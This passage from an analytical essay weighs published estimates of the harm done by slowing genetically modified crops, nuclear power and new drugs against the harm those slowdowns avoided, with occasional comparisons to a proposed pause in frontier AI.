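The $39 billion estimate is more trustworthy than the $69 billion one. The larger estimate applies results from countries that approved the crops to countries that did not, and few African countries approved them. It also values the extra harvest at existing prices, but 28% more maize and 26% more rapeseed worldwide would have lowered those prices. Neither estimate accounts for the higher cost of the seed or the savings on pest control.

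*The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which prices adjust and shoppers distinguish modified from ordinary food. When farmers in every country could choose modified maize, soybean, cotton and sugarcane, the potential yield of maize rose by about 40% in the model, but world crop prices fell by only 1.3% and total consumption of farm products rose by 0.3%. These preliminary results probably understate the benefit, because the model leaves out animal feed, the main use of soybeans. Even so, they show that a large gain in potential yield can have much smaller effects on prices and consumption once farmers and buyers respond to it.

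Studies of individual farms and plots show clear gains. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 such studies. On average, yields rose by 22% (the figure Giddings and colleagues used), pesticide use fell by 37%, and farmers' profits rose by 68%. Insect resistance accounted for most of these gains. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by 9% but did not reduce the quantity of pesticide, because farmers sprayed more of the weedkiller that the crops survive.

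Klümper and Qaim found no sign that industry funding inflated the results, but the evidence that yields rose is stronger than the evidence for how much they rose. For maize alone, their data imply a gain of 18%. *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits* (Pellegrino, Bedini and colleagues, 2018) found a gain of 10% when comparing modified hybrids with nearly identical unmodified ones. It suggests that Klümper and Qaim's figure was higher because they included unpublished reports and book chapters, but this explanation is weak because they found smaller gains in work published outside journals. The close matching of hybrids may matter more, because it keeps other improvements in the seed from being counted as an effect of the modification.

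Comparisons between farmers can also mislead because those who choose new seed may be better farmers to begin with. Random assignment removes this problem, and researchers have used it for two food crops. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Bangladesh of insect-resistant aubergine, the same kind of crop that the Indian minister had stopped. Farmers with the modified seed harvested 51% more per hectare and spent 37.5% less on pesticides. Agrilinks' *Bt Eggplant Adds Revenue, Safety for Farmers in Bangladesh* reports a smaller advantage, about 20%, from a survey of growers, but the randomised trial is better evidence of the seed's own effect.

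The second trial tested one of the forecasts almost directly. Nigeria approved insect-resistant cowpea in 2019, two years later than developers had expected. For *The Impact of Genetically Modified Cowpea on Yields, Postharvest Losses, and Profitability* (2025), Amare, Andam and colleagues gave some communities the new seed, some the seed with fertiliser and insecticide, and others an improved conventional variety. They found that yields were 21% higher with the modified seed, whereas Wesseler and colleagues had assumed 12.5%. Net margins were 49% higher, according to ISAAA's *GM Cowpea Boosts Yields and Profits for Smallholder Farmers in Nigeria* (2025), though results varied widely between farmers. In a companion paper, Amare and colleagues report that farmers who received the seed with fertiliser and insecticide used less insecticide and had fewer days of illness from it.

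The cowpea forecast was therefore too cautious about yields, but it may have been too optimistic about uptake. *Impact evaluation of the use of PBR cowpea in Nigeria* records that the US aid agency hoped Nigerian farmers would use the new seed for a quarter of the crop by 2025, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes awareness and adoption as still limited. Because the trial hands out seed, it cannot show how many farmers would buy it. Nobody has yet measured an effect on stunting or deaths, so the estimate of 100 to 3,000 lives remains a forecast.

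The $1.5 trillion forecast has been less accurate so far. It depends on modified varieties of nearly every crop, but in 2025, ten years into the forecast period, the commercial varieties Barbosa and colleagues could include still covered only four.

### What the slower countries avoided

The feared harm to health has not appeared. The National Academies' committee found no sound evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food, though it warned that linking changes in health to any new crop variety is difficult. The committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. It found no differences in cancer or other diseases that suggested the crops were a cause. This result makes a large effect unlikely, though the comparison could miss a small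 one.

Resistant weeds and insects are a drawback of genetically modified crops. Where farmers relied on glyphosate year after year, the few weeds that could survive it multiplied, and the National Academies called these resistant weeds a major problem for farming. Some insects also evolved resistance to Bt toxins, mainly where farmers had not planted enough ordinary crops nearby to keep susceptible insects breeding.

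Most of this damage reduces the benefit of the crops rather than leaving farmers worse off than before. A farmer whose insect-resistant cotton stops working has to go back to spraying, as farmers without the seed already do. Resistant weeds can do more harm, because they spread to the fields of neighbours who also depend on glyphosate. The yields Hansen and Wingender measured already reflect any losses to resistance, and those yields were slightly higher after 20 years than after ten in the countries that adopted earliest.

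Pollen also carries modified genes into other fields and into wild relatives of the crop. The National Academies found that such gene flow had happened, but found no case where it had harmed the environment. The main cost of gene flow falls on farmers whose customers want unmodified produce. Mexico permitted modified soybean in 2012 and immediately withdrew the permit because honey producers feared for their sales to Europe. Withdrawing the permit protected the producers' income, but only because European buyers and regulators objected to the crop.

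Delay also harmed the environment. Farmers without insect-resistant crops sprayed more insecticide, and lower yields require more land. Hansen and Wingender estimate that without modified crops the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce what it did in 2019, an area about the size of Spain.

Some shoppers did not want genetically modified food whatever the evidence showed, and they valued keeping it out of the food supply. Economists can estimate that value from how much more people will pay for unmodified food. Barbosa and colleagues include such preferences in their model, but most estimates of the benefits lost to slower approval leave them out. Evidence about yields cannot by itself resolve concerns about health, the environment or trust in regulators, according to Choices, a magazine of agricultural economics.

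A ban on cultivation is a poor way to help shoppers who want to avoid genetically modified food. Many countries that forbid farmers to grow the crops still import them. Labels let these shoppers avoid modified food while others can still buy it, although keeping modified and unmodified harvests separate also costs money.

The balance differs by region. Hansen and Wingender's results imply small yield losses in much of Europe, and even Giddings and colleagues think the main cost there was somewhat higher prices for some foods. If enough Europeans valued avoiding the crops, the delay could have been worth it to them. That argument is much harder to make for Sub-Saharan Africa, where the lost harvests were larger and many people had too little to eat.

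### What regulators learned, and how Europe changed its rules

Most of the evidence on safety came from the countries that went ahead. North Americans ate the crops for 20 years, and Europeans served as the comparison group. Governments that waited therefore got the information a delay is supposed to provide, at little risk to their own citizens. A worldwide pause in frontier AI would offer no such comparison, because no country would go ahead.

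Few governments acted on what they learned about genetically modified crops. Hansen and Wingender find that countries rarely change their policy once they have set it. Parts of Africa are an exception. *Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, a study of regulation in the region, links recent reforms there to growing experience with the crops and to the National Academies' finding of little evidence of environmental harm.

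The EU has changed its rules, but mainly for newer methods. Its law on genetically modified organisms dates from 2001, before breeders could edit a plant's own genes precisely. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with new methods of mutation fell under that law. The European Commission published a study of the question in 2021 and proposed new rules in 2023. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

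The rules cover plants in which breeders have made targeted mutations or inserted genes from a plant that could naturally cross with the crop. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories:

- Category 1 plants have only changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators have verified this, they treat the plants as conventional. Seed bags must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use the seed.
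- Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, and member states may ban their cultivation.

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, crops containing genes from unrelated species, such as Bt maize, remain under the 2001 law. The reform therefore leaves restrictions on the same crops that Hansen and Wingender studied when they estimated the cost of going without them. It eases approval for plants similar to those produced by conventional breeding, but not for insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops, despite two decades of experience with them elsewhere.

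Before July 2028, the Commission must still write the detailed procedures for verifying category 1 plants. The courts could also intervene. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by the campaign group GMWatch, reports that in September 2026 the Slovak government challenged the regulation at the EU's Court of Justice, and a German organic breeding association and others brought a separate case before the General Court.

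## Nuclear power: what would have been built, and what was burned instead

Nuclear reactors emit almost no air pollution while they run, whereas coal, oil and gas plants emit fine particles and gases that contribute to fatal heart and lung disease. A country that closes reactors or builds fewer usually burns more of these fuels instead. Much of the harm from holding back nuclear power therefore came from the extra coal, oil and gas that was burned.

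Three accidents did most to turn people against nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and one at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Worldwide, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl and only 194 in the three decades after it, according to The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016).

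To estimate the deaths from this slowdown, researchers need to know how much nuclear electricity the world lost and how many people died from the fuels burned instead. They can measure the lost electricity fairly well when a government closes a working reactor, but it is much harder to estimate how many more reactors would have been built. Depending on that number, estimates range from about a thousand deaths a year to a hundred thousand or more.

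### Germany: reactors that already existed

Germany had 17 working reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in Japan. Because of the accident, the government closed eight of them within months, another in 2015 and a tenth in 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what these closures cost. Its counterfactual is modest, since the alternative was to leave working reactors running.

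Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output from 2010 to 2017. They used it to predict how much each plant would generate with and without the closures, and took the difference. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Lignite, a soft brown coal, supplied much of the rest.

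| Effect of the closures | Cost, billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher cost of generating and importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Avoided cost of accidents and waste | −0.2 |
| Total (the rows differ slightly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

Most of the total comes from 1,100 deaths a year, which Jarvis and colleagues value at $7.9 million each.

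*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) points out that coal and gas plants would have generated less electricity if the reactors had stayed open. Supporters of the phase-out argue that wind and solar power replaced the reactors, and renewable output did grow quickly while coal and gas generation fell overall. Because of that fall, a simple comparison of coal use before and after the closures would have missed these deaths.

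The number of deaths is less certain than the amount of coal burned. Jarvis and colleagues also used readings from air-quality monitors near the power plants to estimate the deaths. This lowered the estimated cost of the deaths to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They prefer their higher estimate because the monitor method covers fewer pollutants and only the 7.5% of Germans who live within 20 km of a fossil-fuel plant.

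Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their cost estimate to €3–8 billion a year in the journal version, from $12.2 billion (about €11 billion) in the working paper. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the revised study uses data up to 2019 and attributes less coal use to the closures because it allows for their having sped up investment in renewables. That allowance probably accounts for only part of the fall, since a similar one in the working paper reduced the total by just $1.8 billion. The value placed on a life matters more. Using $3 million instead of $7.9 million reduced the working paper's total to $6.4 billion, with no change in the number of deaths.

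*The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates a higher total of 24,000 premature deaths. An earlier version gave 19,200 and assumed that coal supplied 98% of the replacement electricity. In the model of Jarvis and colleagues, coal and lignite together supplied only about two thirds.

These death tolls don't include the political harm of relying on imported fuel. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany was buying 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia, according to Deschenes. Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026) reports that nuclear power's share of Europe's electricity has fallen from about a third in 1990 to about 15%, and that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen now calls the turn away from nuclear power a strategic mistake.

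### Japan: dirtier air and colder homes

Within about a year of the Fukushima accident, Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors, which had supplied around 30% of its electricity. Imported fossil fuel replaced much of that supply, and electricity prices rose. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), by two economists at Northwestern University, summarises two studies of the consequences.

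Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused about 4,500 additional deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, because people used less electricity, including for heating. Kharecha and Sato estimated that Japan could have avoided about 23,000 premature deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017. These figures come to roughly 1,100 and 3,300 deaths a year. They cover different causes of death, so both losses could have happened.

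The deaths from cold show that slowing a technology can do harm even when what replaces it is clean. If Japan had replaced its reactors with expensive solar power, people on low incomes might still have turned down their heating.

### The United States: reactors that nobody built

Poberejsky and Gex estimate how many more reactors the United States would have had without the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They use a method called synthetic control, which combines other countries into a weighted average, with weights chosen so that its number of reactors resembles the American one before 1979. They treat the later growth of this "synthetic" United States as what would have happened without the accident. By 2020 it had 284 reactors, 188 more than the 96 in the real United States.

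The choice of comparison countries largely determines this gap. Poberejsky and Gex argue against using Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which also cut back on reactors, because the accident may have affected them too. They favour countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. But if high costs or weak demand stopped construction in some of the excluded countries, the same could have happened in the United States without any accident. The match before 1979 is also uneven. In 1970 the real United States had 78 reactors and the synthetic one had 49.

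Poberejsky and Gex estimate the deaths by holding total electricity output constant and assuming the extra nuclear power would have replaced oil first, then coal, then gas. This would have avoided 30.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1979 and 2020. They assume 40 premature deaths per million tonnes, mostly from the harmful particles that fossil-fuel plants emit along with the carbon dioxide, which gives about 1.23 million deaths (30,700 × 40).

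Their headline figure of about 2.3 million avoided deaths depends on a further assumption that new reactors would have become far more powerful, with a capacity of about 4,000 megawatts each in 2020 instead of the actual 1,250. In this scenario, these larger reactors provide 70% of the extra capacity, and nuclear power supplies about 94% of US electricity. The avoided emissions rise to 56.5 billion tonnes, which at 40 deaths per million tonnes gives 2.26 million avoided deaths.

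The assumption about reactor size is based on patent counts. Poberejsky and Gex found that in years when inventors received more patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", builders started larger reactors, by about 7 megawatts per additional patent. These patents became rare after 1979. They estimate how many would have been granted without the accident, and convert the shortfall into megawatts.

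This is weak evidence. That patent category excludes most reactor technology, which has its own categories, and patents for reactors and for nuclear power plants showed no clear link with reactor size. Reactors also stopped growing in countries that kept building them. Poberejsky and Gex think the American accident discouraged research everywhere, but size also has practical limits. A grid has to survive the sudden failure of its largest generator, which becomes harder as generators get bigger.

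The lower figure of 1.23 million deaths is therefore the better of the two, though it may still be too high. Poberejsky and Gex also cite a study that found 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, which emits roughly a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That rate would give about 750,000 deaths. The true rate may be lower still. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, a US National Research Council report found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths that year. The rate behind Poberejsky and Gex's 1.23 million figure would give more than 30,000. But American coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s, so using a single rate for all years could understate the early deaths.

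### The world after Chernobyl

The largest estimate comes from a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and compared the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after 1986. On average it fell by 0.301 reactors per country per year. They assume that growth would otherwise have continued at the earlier rate for 38 years:

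0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 reactors

To estimate the effect on health, Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. After a nuclear plant opened, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth. They converted this drop into a reduction in fine particles and then into longer life expectancy, which gave 816,058 life-years per plant. Multiplying by 389 gives the published total of about 318 million life-years.

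Makarin and colleagues write that the figure "should not be interpreted literally". They offer it as a sign that the harm to health was large, and they could not quantify the accidents avoided.

The count of missing reactors is very uncertain. If the calculation adjusts for each country's income, growth falls by 0.683 reactors a year instead of 0.301, and the number missing rises to about 880, twice the 441 reactors now operating worldwide. Even with the original method, the margin of error runs from roughly 70 missing reactors to 710.

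Makarin and colleagues also measure net growth, so closing an old reactor lowers their count as much as not building a new one. Counting only openings gives a smaller loss. If reactors had kept opening at the average pace of the 32 years before Chernobyl, about 190 more would have opened over the next three decades.

The health calculation also multiplies 389 reactors by 816,058 life-years per plant, but a plant often has several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants. At that ratio, 389 reactors would make up about 226 plants, and the loss would fall to 184 million life-years. The life-expectancy figures also describe the benefit of breathing cleaner air for a lifetime, so the calculation credits a reactor that would have opened in 2020 with as much benefit as one that would have opened in 1987.

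The American part of the estimate is hard to believe. Makarin and colleagues attribute a loss of 141 million life-years in the United States to 173 missing reactors. Poberejsky and Gex, who use a death rate that is already high, attribute 3.54 million deaths to all emissions from US power plants between 1979 and 2020. Even if the missing reactors had prevented every one of those deaths, the people who died would have had to lose an average of about 40 years of life. Most people who die from air pollution are old and lose closer to ten years.

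### The estimates on one scale

The table converts each estimate into deaths per year. For Makarin and colleagues, this requires another assumption, the number of years of life lost per death. The investment writer Joachim Klement, in *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, divides the 318 million life-years by 80, a full lifespan, to get 4 million deaths. Assuming ten years lost per death would give 32 million.

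The table also includes an estimate, from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, of 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for "some countries" that turned away from nuclear power. Supporters of an AI pause use this list as evidence that societies can resist valuable technologies. The last row comes from Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), which estimates that the world's reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

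| Estimate | Place and period | Counterfactual | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, working paper | Germany, 2011–2017 | Ten closed reactors keep running | 1,100 |
| Neidell and colleagues | Japan, 2011–2014 | Electricity prices do not rise | 1,100 |
| Kharecha and Sato | Japan, 2011–2017 | Less fossil fuel | 3,300 |
| AI Impacts | "Some countries", from 1964 | Countries do not turn away from nuclear power | 1,000–10,000 |
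| Poberejsky and Gex | United States, 1979–2020 | 188 more reactors by 2020 | 30,000 |
| Poberejsky and Gex | United States, 1979–2020 | 188 more reactors, and much larger ones | 55,000 |
| Makarin and colleagues | World, 38 years from 1986 | 389 more reactors | 105,000 at 80 years per death; 840,000 at ten |
| Kharecha and Hansen | World, 1971–2009 | No nuclear power at all | 47,000 prevented |

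The amount of electricity explains most of the spread. Poberejsky and Gex's lower estimate is 27 times the German one. The unbuilt reactors in their estimate would have generated roughly 700 terawatt-hours a year on average, about 13 times what Germany lost. The rest comes from the death rate. They assume about 42 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, whereas Jarvis and colleagues' results imply 21 per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, some of which gas and imports replaced.

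The AI Impacts range fits Germany and Japan together but is too low if the United States would have built 188 more reactors. Kharecha and Hansen's estimate suggests that the global figure from Makarin and colleagues is too high. The 389 unbuilt reactors would have opened gradually, so on average about 195 would have been running, fewer than half as many as the world already had. They would probably not have prevented more deaths than the whole existing fleet.

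The estimate that closing working reactors in Germany and Japan caused thousands of deaths a year is therefore well supported. An estimate of tens of thousands a year for the worldwide slowdown is plausible, but only if companies would otherwise have built more reactors.

### How much of the decline came from caution

The American and worldwide estimates attribute the entire shortfall to an accident and the reaction to it, but the two studies disagree about which accident. Poberejsky and Gex attribute 188 missing American reactors to Three Mile Island, while Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 to Chernobyl, and many of these must be the same reactors.

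The timing suggests that Three Mile Island did more than Chernobyl to slow reactor openings in the US. US regulators stopped issuing construction permits after 1979 and did not approve another new reactor until 2012. A reactor takes about seven and a half years to build, so most that opened in the early 1980s had permits from the 1970s. Few were left to finish by 1986, and American openings would have slowed even if Chernobyl had never happened. Chernobyl may have mattered more in other countries. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, attributes the slowdown mainly to longer construction delays in democracies.

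But the American industry was in trouble before either accident. Permits peaked at 23 in 1974, and about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing too slowly to justify all the planned plants. Utilities also took on more than they could manage. A public power company in Washington State tried to build five reactors at once, at three sites and with three designs, and ended up with one of the largest municipal bond defaults in US history.

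The accident still made things much worse. Companies had abandoned only three reactors during construction before 1979, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. They never finished 42 of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident. Some of these would probably have been abandoned anyway because of weak demand and rising costs. If caution accounts for half of the reactors that were never built, it accounts for roughly half of the deaths, or about 600,000 in Poberejsky and Gex's more modest scenario.

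Construction costs are hard to separate from caution, because safety rules are one reason costs rose. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators adding requirements during construction, which forced builders to change work they had already done. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose less in several other countries and fell in South Korea. The technology therefore cannot explain the whole American increase.

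Regulation doesn't explain all of the rise in the cost of building American reactors. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as supervising workers, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. Construction is still expensive in the United States. Two new reactors in Georgia went from an estimated $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each and took four to six years to build.

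The fossil-fuel industry also encouraged the caution. Makarin and colleagues examined about 37,000 votes on nuclear bills by members of the US Congress. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more money from fossil-fuel companies, especially on closely contested bills. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by coal miners' unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident, but did not talk more about health or clean air in general.

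This is good evidence that coal and oil interests took advantage of the accident, but it does not show how many reactors their lobbying prevented. The British parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and by 1986 American companies had already stopped ordering reactors. The accident itself also frightened the public. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% right after Chernobyl.

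### What the slowdown avoided

Fewer reactors mean fewer chances of a serious accident, which is very expensive. The highest cost estimate for Fukushima is about $750 billion over 40 years, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that governments have spent nearly a trillion dollars on cleanup and compensation after Chernobyl.

Jarvis and colleagues calculate how likely an accident would have to be for Germany's closures to break even. They assume the reactors would otherwise have run for up to ten years longer, so the closures reduced nuclear output over 21 years. At $12 billion a year, the closures cost about $250 billion over that time. Avoiding a $750 billion accident would justify that cost only if the chance of one was at least about 1 in 3.

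The real chance was far lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an accident as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years was at most about 1%. At the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 10, still about ten times that risk. At that cost, an accident ten times as costly as Fukushima could change the result, but only if it were as likely as one on Fukushima's scale.

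If Makarin and colleagues' 389 extra reactors had the same accident rate as existing ones, they would have added roughly an 8% to 19% chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima. Avoiding that risk was a real benefit of the worldwide slowdown, but it is small compared with tens of thousands of deaths a year from air pollution.

Radiation has also killed fewer people than many feared. Chernobyl probably caused thousands of cancer cases. A United Nations committee found no health effects from radiation among people living near Fukushima and expects none that researchers could detect. The evacuation did more harm, with 2,313 deaths among evacuees from causes other than radiation.

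Jarvis and colleagues cite studies that estimate the combined cost of long-term nuclear waste storage and accident risk at only €1–4 per megawatt-hour. Even at ten times the figure they use, the closures would have saved Germany $2 billion a year in these costs.

Nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, is harder to account for. Facilities that make or recycle reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs. Germany's closures probably had little effect on this risk, but hundreds of extra reactors worldwide could have increased it, particularly if more countries had made their own fuel. Poberejsky and Gex regret that the United States cut research on breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. That fuel is usually plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. None of the estimates in the table includes the benefit of avoiding proliferation, though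 a single nuclear war could kill more people than the table counts in total.

Many people also valued not having to live with a risk they feared. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues think people overestimated the danger of reactors and underestimated the danger of coal smoke. They may well be right, but the relief people felt was still a benefit that the estimates leave out.

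The slowdown may have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies kept using old reactors instead of building safer ones. Relative to reactors in other countries, theirs became almost four years older on average, and the predicted risk of an incident at each one rose by about a quarter of its usual level. The older designs would have an estimated 1,000 serious core accidents per 100 million years of operation, compared with 3 to 60 for the newer ones.

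This partly offsets the benefit of having fewer reactors, but probably not by much. The first reactor with a newer design did not open until 1996, so many of the reactors that were never built would have used older designs. Because electricity demand was rising, owners might also have kept the old reactors running alongside the new ones.

A pause in frontier AI would likewise keep people using existing models for longer. That would be a drawback if the next models would have been safer, as newer reactors were. Supporters of a pause expect the next models to be more dangerous, in which case the delay would be part of the benefit.

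## Slowdowns that prevented harm: medicines, ozone-depleting chemicals and false alarms

Caution about Golden Rice, other modified crops and nuclear power probably did more harm than it prevented, at least in the places it hurt most. Other slowdowns protected people from real dangers. Medicines allow the closest comparison of these outcomes, because researchers have estimated both the harm regulators did by delaying drugs and the harm they did by approving drugs that turned out to be dangerous.

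### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by blocking something good or by allowing something harmful. In drug trials, statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error. Environmental researchers call restricting something harmless a "false positive", or false alarm, and failing to restrict something harmful a "false negative". These terms are easy to confuse, so "mistaken refusal" and "mistaken approval" are clearer. A long delay to a good product counts as a mistaken refusal while it lasts.

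Newspapers can often name the people a bad drug injured, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, describes these patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard". Because the harm from delay is harder to see, officials have a reason to be too strict. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* similarly argues that people blame regulators for approving something that goes badly, but rarely for failing to approve something good.

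A regulator who wanted to do the least harm would weight the size of each possible error by its probability. Suppose a product would do good worth B if it is safe and harm worth H if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is p. Blocking it is the better choice when p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + H). If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the regulator should block the product when it is more likely than not to be unsafe. If the harm is 99 times as large, any chance above 1% is enough. According to the National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that when the possible harm is many times larger than the benefit, a reasonable doubt about safety may justify a restriction.

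### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it damaged the limbs and organs of their unborn children. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, and many died in infancy. The company withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to the deformities.

In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who handled the application at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence, partly because some patients had reported nerve damage. The application was still open when reports of birth defects came from Europe. The FDA found 17 affected American children, some of whose mothers had taken samples that the company gave doctors for trials. West Germany, with less than a third of the US population, had several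 thousand affected births. The delay of about a year may therefore have spared thousands of American children.

The delay worked because, as with modified crops, the evidence came from countries that had gone ahead. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide and might well have approved it eventually. Kelsey was right to doubt the evidence that the drug was safe, but could not have known about the danger to unborn children. If every country had waited, Kelsey would have had to discover that danger through better testing.

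Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked. They already had to show that it was safe. The Cato Institute cites two drug researchers who think the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the usual safety tests on rodents would not have revealed the damage.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first major estimate of the law's cost in 1973. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model that closely matched the number of new drugs before 1962. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the agency, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was lower by 25 a year, or about 60%.

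According to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre in Chicago, Peltzman then compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the loss of effective drugs that never reached it. He found that the loss was larger, and that the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

The fall in new drugs is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too, which suggests that researchers were running out of easy discoveries, although the American fall was steeper. The FDA later reviewed medicines approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This makes it hard to accept Peltzman's conclusion that few useless drugs had been on sale, which he based on the assumption that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work. The law probably delayed or prevented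 some good drugs, but it also removed more bad ones than Peltzman thought.

### What faster reviews gained and lost

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug reviews. Companies pay the FDA to hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide most applications within a fixed time. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 life-years.

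The two figures measure different things. Philipson and colleagues used sales data, rather than a count of patients saved by getting drugs sooner, to estimate that the faster reviews were worth $14–31 billion to patients and drug companies together. They then converted the money into life-years at $100,000 each. About $7–11 billion of the total went to the companies. Counting only the benefit to patients reduces the gain to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years.

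The loss, by contrast, comes from estimates of how many people the withdrawn drugs harmed. Philipson and colleagues sought the largest possible estimate by attributing every withdrawal to faster review and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the loss at $5.6–16.6 billion at most. The higher figure is based on a value of about $300,000 per life-year. At that value, the $14–31 billion gain would equal only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, about the same size as the loss.

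A more serious problem is that the count of people harmed relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, and the reports implied 1,349 deaths. In a 2005 Lancet study, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues instead compared patients who took different painkillers in a large Californian health plan. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

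If 44% of those cases were fatal, as they assumed, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues put the loss at 16.2 years of life per death, which gives a total of 630,000 to 1 million life-years, more than ten times their upper limit for all the withdrawn drugs. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, objected that the death estimate came from a mathematical model, but the estimate of life-years saved by faster review also comes from a model.

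A slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to faster review. Faster review still did more harm than good if it caused more than a certain share of them, between a seventh and a half depending on which estimates are right.

Vioxx also shows that the victims of a mistaken approval can be hard to identify. Thalidomide caused deformities so unusual that a few cases were enough for doctors to notice, but heart attacks are common, so no family could tell whether Vioxx had caused one. Harm from a new technology can be as hard to see as harm from a delay if the technology only makes a common problem more frequent.

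### How strict a drug trial should be

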